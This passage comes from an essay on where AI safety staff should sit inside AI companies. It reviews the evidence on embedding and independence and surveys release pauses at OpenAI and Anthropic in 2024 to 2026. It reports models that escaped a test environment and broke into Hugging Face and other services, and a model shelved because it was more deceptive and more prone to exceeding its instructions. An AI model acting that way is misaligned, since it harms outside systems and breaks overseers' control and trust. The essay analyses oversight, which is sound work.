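A new member of a separate safety organization also eats lunch with colleagues, admires some of them and learns which opinions they consider foolish. One of those opinions might be that a release is safe enough. An evaluator who doubts a risk that most colleagues worry about could keep quiet for the same reason Ben did.

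Like-minded people tend to push one another further in the direction they already lean. Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie's *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007) reports an experiment in which about 60 people from two Colorado cities, one liberal and one conservative, discussed climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions in small groups with others from their own city. Afterward the liberal groups were mostly more liberal and the conservative groups more conservative, even when they answered anonymously. Disagreement within the groups also shrank. The discussions were short, and a safety unit that spends every day on one subject might shift further.

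The result could be contempt for product staff. A unit that thinks the engineers are reckless will read their explanations uncharitably and may dismiss a correct one, such as the faulty scoring program in Ana's case. That would cause some needless delays, and the unit would lose credibility it will need when its concerns are right.

The choice of structure partly determines which group will influence the researcher. In a strict safety unit, researchers with a custodial orientation, who accept the group's habits as they find them, would at least keep those habits strict, and a company might reasonably prefer that for release reviewers. But for a researcher testing whether a safety method works, adopting colleagues' alarm is nearly as bad as adopting their confidence.

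### A comparison that would help

None of the studies above measured how AI safety researchers see the purpose of their job, in either structure. The evidence about auditors, reporters and examiners makes it plausible that daily contact with a team leads people to identify with it, judge it more leniently and see their own job differently. That evidence is strongest for the link between identification and lenient judgments, weak on whether daily contact produces the identification, and weaker still on whether people's view of their job changes.

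A company could test this by randomly assigning new safety staff who agree to it. Half would sit with capabilities teams and half would join a separate unit, with the same pay and access to models. Outside researchers would question the recruits before they start and again after three, six and twelve months. The questions should distinguish wanting to change how the job is done from wanting to change its purpose.

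The researchers would also give everyone the same files of evidence about invented models, some with serious faults, and ask whether each model was ready for release. Recruits would answer some files anonymously and others in front of their own managers. If embedded recruits objected anonymously but not in front of their managers, they would be withholding concerns they still held. If their anonymous answers also grew more lenient and they missed more of the planted faults, their judgment would have worsened. If they instead raised fewer false alarms and missed no more faults, their judgment would have improved. The researchers could use the same files to check whether members of the separate unit had become too quick to object.

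The study would have to keep following people after they quit. Otherwise, if the most worried embedded recruits left after six months, the average measured concern would fall even though nobody had changed their mind.

The main obstacle to testing this is the number of people needed. An 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation requires about 63 people in each group. But members of a team influence one another, so four recruits on one team provide less information than four independent people. If a fifth of the variation in their answers comes from the team they join, the requirement rises by a factor of 1 + (3 × 0.2) = 1.6, to about 100 in each group. The total of about 200 is roughly as many people as OpenAI had working on safety in May 2026, so several companies would have to take part.

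## Who has slowed or stopped a release or a training run

Until several companies run an experiment like that, the most direct evidence from AI developers comes from a few occasions when safety conflicted with speed. In May 2024, OpenAI kept to its launch date. Since July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic have slowed down at least four times between them. They have usually explained why, but rarely said who made the decision.

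### GPT-4o's week of testing

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. The Wall Street Journal later reported that executives wanted to get ahead of Google's developer conference, which began the next day. According to The Washington Post, some safety staff felt pressured to rush new tests for catastrophic risks to meet the launch date. The company had invited employees to a launch party before the testing began, and the staff finished the tests in one week.

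OpenAI told the Post that it hadn't cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of Preparedness, the team responsible for the tests, said the team had been able to finish them in a week, but that this was not the best way to do it.

OpenAI had two separate safety teams at the time, Preparedness and Superalignment, but the testers still got only a week. Preparedness could report a bad result, but the company's leaders set the date and decided whether to launch.

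By then OpenAI also had a written rule, the Preparedness Framework, which it had published the previous December. The framework sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but a threshold can stop a launch only if testers have had time to find out whether the model crosses it.

### OpenAI's pauses in the summer of 2026

Two years later, OpenAI paused AI training after its models escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face and four other services. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that this was the first time the company had halted any part of its AI development over safety. Before the pause, staff had told Wired about pressure to ship, and Mark Chen had justified the July merger of safety and research partly by the faster release schedule.

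Immediately after the incident, the company stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. It then decided case by case which runs could safely resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release.

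OpenAI imposed a second restriction after testing Astra, an unreleased model that had played no part in the Hugging Face incident. On 6 August it concluded that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities in the model. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines that level as the ability either to find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI paused all internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the Preparedness Framework required the company to slow development until it had the right safeguards.

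The two restrictions are separate, although OpenAI explained them together. The framework accounts for the limits on Astra. The two-week pause came after the Hugging Face incident and also covered some of Astra's training, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). The company told reporters, however, that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to that incident.

Some work stopped for longer than two weeks. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, and on 1 September it was still holding back some smaller experiments. That day it also confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level, and it judged the model's safeguards good enough for release.

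OpenAI said the security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total. It estimated that the new monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. Experts told Fortune that OpenAI had probably spent $4 million to $15 million on computing power to investigate the hack, but that figure doesn't include the cost of the pause.

All this happened within weeks of the merger. OpenAI stopped training even after moving safety into research, so such a move does not always remove all restraint. The case is weaker evidence against claims about full embedding, because the merger did not go that far.

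The merger also may not have caused the restraint. OpenAI first published the framework in 2023, when Preparedness was a separate team, and many of the people applying it in August had probably learned their jobs before the merger. If daily contact with capabilities staff changes what people object to, the effect may not be noticeable after only a few weeks. The company had also just suffered a very public security failure, which might have forced a pause under any structure. A separate safety organization might have paused sooner or for longer, or insisted on more secure test environments before any model escaped.

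The wording of the rules may have mattered more than the reporting lines. OpenAI acted when it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, 25 days before it announced that Astra had reached that level. If the company had waited for proof, it could have kept training for most of August.

One of the monitoring rules it introduced that month works the same way. When the system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

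A rule like this puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue. OpenAI has not explained what happens if the research team is sure that an alert is false and the security team isn't.

### The October release that OpenAI dropped

On 28 September OpenAI said it was holding back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers had raised concerns (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorized behavior.

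Beaumont called this a delay, but *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that OpenAI would not release the model at all. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) includes Jain's fuller explanation that the model had scored poorly on alignment tests, was more prone to deception than earlier models, and was more likely to exceed its instructions in pursuit of a task.

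Of these episodes, this one, which happened under the merged structure, is the best public example of staff concerns changing a release. OpenAI hasn't said who made the decision or whether anyone argued for launching. The company also had a commercial reason to hold back an agent that customers couldn't trust. The case is therefore little evidence of how OpenAI would treat a finding that mattered for safety but not for sales.

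Jackson gave OpenAI credit for the decision but argued that no private company should make it. That objection would still apply if OpenAI had a different internal structure.

### Anthropic's pretraining delay

Anthropic slowed down before training had begun, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay on 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that stopping AI development was neither feasible nor desirable, but that the industry needed to slow down enough to get through a dangerous period safely.

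Anthropic put off pretraining its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to the passage quoted in StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. It had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security for these models than it could then meet. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. He wrote "we" throughout, so it isn't clear whether the idea came from him, safety staff or the people who would have run the training.

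Using its own model, the AI Futures Project, which forecasts the development of advanced AI, estimated that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 5 to 7% of the delay. Lifland (2026), who reported the estimate in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thought it slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic is delaying one training run while the rest of its research continues.

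Lifland expected more from another of Amodei's announcements. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research to improve the capabilities of later ones. If the company did this throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, the forecasting model predicts that it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

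The six weeks may still have been useful despite these figures. Amodei wanted the time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, and Anthropic could make real progress on both even if dangerous capabilities arrive only three days later.

It's harder to tell how much the delay cost the company. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have used the processors for post-training anyway. Another replied that someone would probably expose a fake pause announced so publicly. Investors didn't seem to mind the delay, as Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened that day, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026).

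Moving staff is probably a bigger commitment. Nolan reports that Anthropic had already transferred dozens of technical staff, mainly from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models.

This reverses embedding, because people who know the training code go to work on safety. They could bring much of the knowledge that embedded researchers acquire, without answering to a manager with a launch date. They may also bring their old team's view of which risks matter.

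### People who left

Some safety staff had given up on changing these companies from inside. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported his warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. He later spoke at a protest outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading. The more than 100 people who attended wanted a ban on using AI models to build more capable successors.

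David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, published an essay in October explaining why he had quit. He told NPR that the company's "culture is broken" (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*). According to Digital Market Reports, OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slowed down when it needed to. The August pause and the dropped October release support at least the claim about slowing down, but they don't rule out a culture in which people find it hard to object.

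On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, an essay calling on others to follow. Leaving can be a powerful protest because the company loses someone it finds hard to replace, and the person who left can speak more freely.

If many people take this advice, though, the companies will lose those most likely to object to the next launch. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that the members who care most about an organization's quality are often the first to leave when it declines. He also thought the threat of leaving could make complaints more effective, so a safety team may gain more from threatening to leave than from leaving.

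Many people with similar worries have stayed. Axios spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI, and Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models entirely. Employees who knew what a release could mean feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

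OpenAI told Axios it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so harmed its own interests.

The Axios article wasn't a survey, so it can't show what share of either company's staff feel this way or whether embedded staff worry less than others. Not everyone was afraid to speak openly. In September, Anthropic's alignment lead wrote publicly that development was quickly becoming too fast "for us to keep safe", but he was quoting an essay by his chief executive, so he took fairly little risk in saying it.

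### Objections that outsiders never see

Public resignations are a poor measure of how often managers act on staff objections. Suppose staff at one company raise 50 serious objections a year and managers act on 40 of them. If a fifth of the people whose objections fail resign in public, outsiders see two resignations. At a second company, staff are so afraid of their managers that they raise only five objections, and managers act on none. At the same rate of resignation, outsiders see only one, even though the second company has a much worse record.

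Successful objections mostly go unreported. A researcher might persuade the head of post-training to drop a reward that teaches the model to cheat. The team might replace it within days, and neither person would have any reason to tell a journalist.

Companies publicize some of their decisions to slow down and choose which ones, so outsiders learn about successes mainly from companies that want credit for them. They learn about failures mainly from people angry enough to leave.

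This probably distorts the comparison between structures. When embedding works, the result is often a small fix that nobody outside the team hears about. When it fails because researchers have come to share their colleagues' outlook, they have no reason to resign in protest. A separate safety organization is more likely to have a public name and leaders whose departure makes the news, so its failures attract more attention. OpenAI's many public failures involving separate teams may partly reflect how visible those teams were.

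Someone with access to a company's records could partly correct for this by counting both the objections that managers accepted and those they rejected. Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators who have roughly the same access as employees, and Amodei wants the law to require this of all frontier developers. These evaluators would still miss objections that staff never raised.

### Structure, leadership, thresholds and competition

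| Episode | Where safety staff sat | Who raised the concern | Who decided | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o testing, May 2024 | Separate teams with their own heads | Safety staff | OpenAI's leaders | One week of testing, then launch |
| OpenAI's training pause, summer 2026 | Own teams, inside research | Not public; it followed the Hugging Face incident | Not public | Two-week pause |
| Astra restrictions, August 2026 | Own teams, inside research | Evaluators and experts | Not public; the framework required action | Largest run on hold until 28 August |
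| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Own teams, inside research | Researchers | Not public | OpenAI dropped the October release |
| Anthropic's pretraining, November 2026 | Alignment on the research side, other safety staff elsewhere | Not public | Not public; the chief executive announced it | Delay of at least six weeks |

The first row looks less cautious than the next three, which suggests that a separate reporting line isn't enough to slow a company down. This doesn't show that the merged structure is better, because much else had changed by 2026. OpenAI's models had become capable of serious cyberattacks, one group of them had just carried out a real one, and the company was under far more outside pressure.

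Leadership fits the pattern better. In 2024 OpenAI's leaders wanted to launch in May. In September 2026 Altman was saying that safety, not business pressure, had to set the company's pace, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), and Amodei was calling for the whole industry to slow down. Chief executives can say such things without meaning them, but both companies did slow down shortly before or after these statements. The drawback of relying on chief executives is that they can usually end the delays they announce. Anthropic has said it will extend its delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January, but its own leaders will make that judgment.

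Outsiders can check whether a company follows a threshold it has published. The restrictions on Astra are the only slowdown in the table that a company tied to a rule it had already published. OpenAI committed to that rule in 2023, before it had a model that the rule would restrict. Anthropic announced its higher standard and its delay together, so outsiders could not have known beforehand that it would wait. A threshold is still only as reliable as the tests used to apply it, and the company that wrote it can change it. OpenAI said in August that it would revise its framework.

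A company loses less of its lead by delaying if its rivals wait too. Amodei wrote that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with a three-month lead would therefore give up about half of it by waiting six weeks alone. A few hours after his essay appeared, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. According to *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026), they wrote that OpenAI had taken a similar step with its next flagship model. Amodei would probably see this as an example of his "Race to the Top", in which one company's good practice pushes others to match it. The two companies may also have been responding separately to the same frightening results.

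These episodes provide the least evidence about the case where structure should matter most, when safety staff want to stop and the chief executive doesn't. By the 2026 slowdowns, leaders at both companies were publicly arguing for caution, so safety staff may not have needed much independence to be heard. In 2024, OpenAI's leaders wanted to beat a rival's event, and a separate team with no power over the launch date had to fit its tests into one week.
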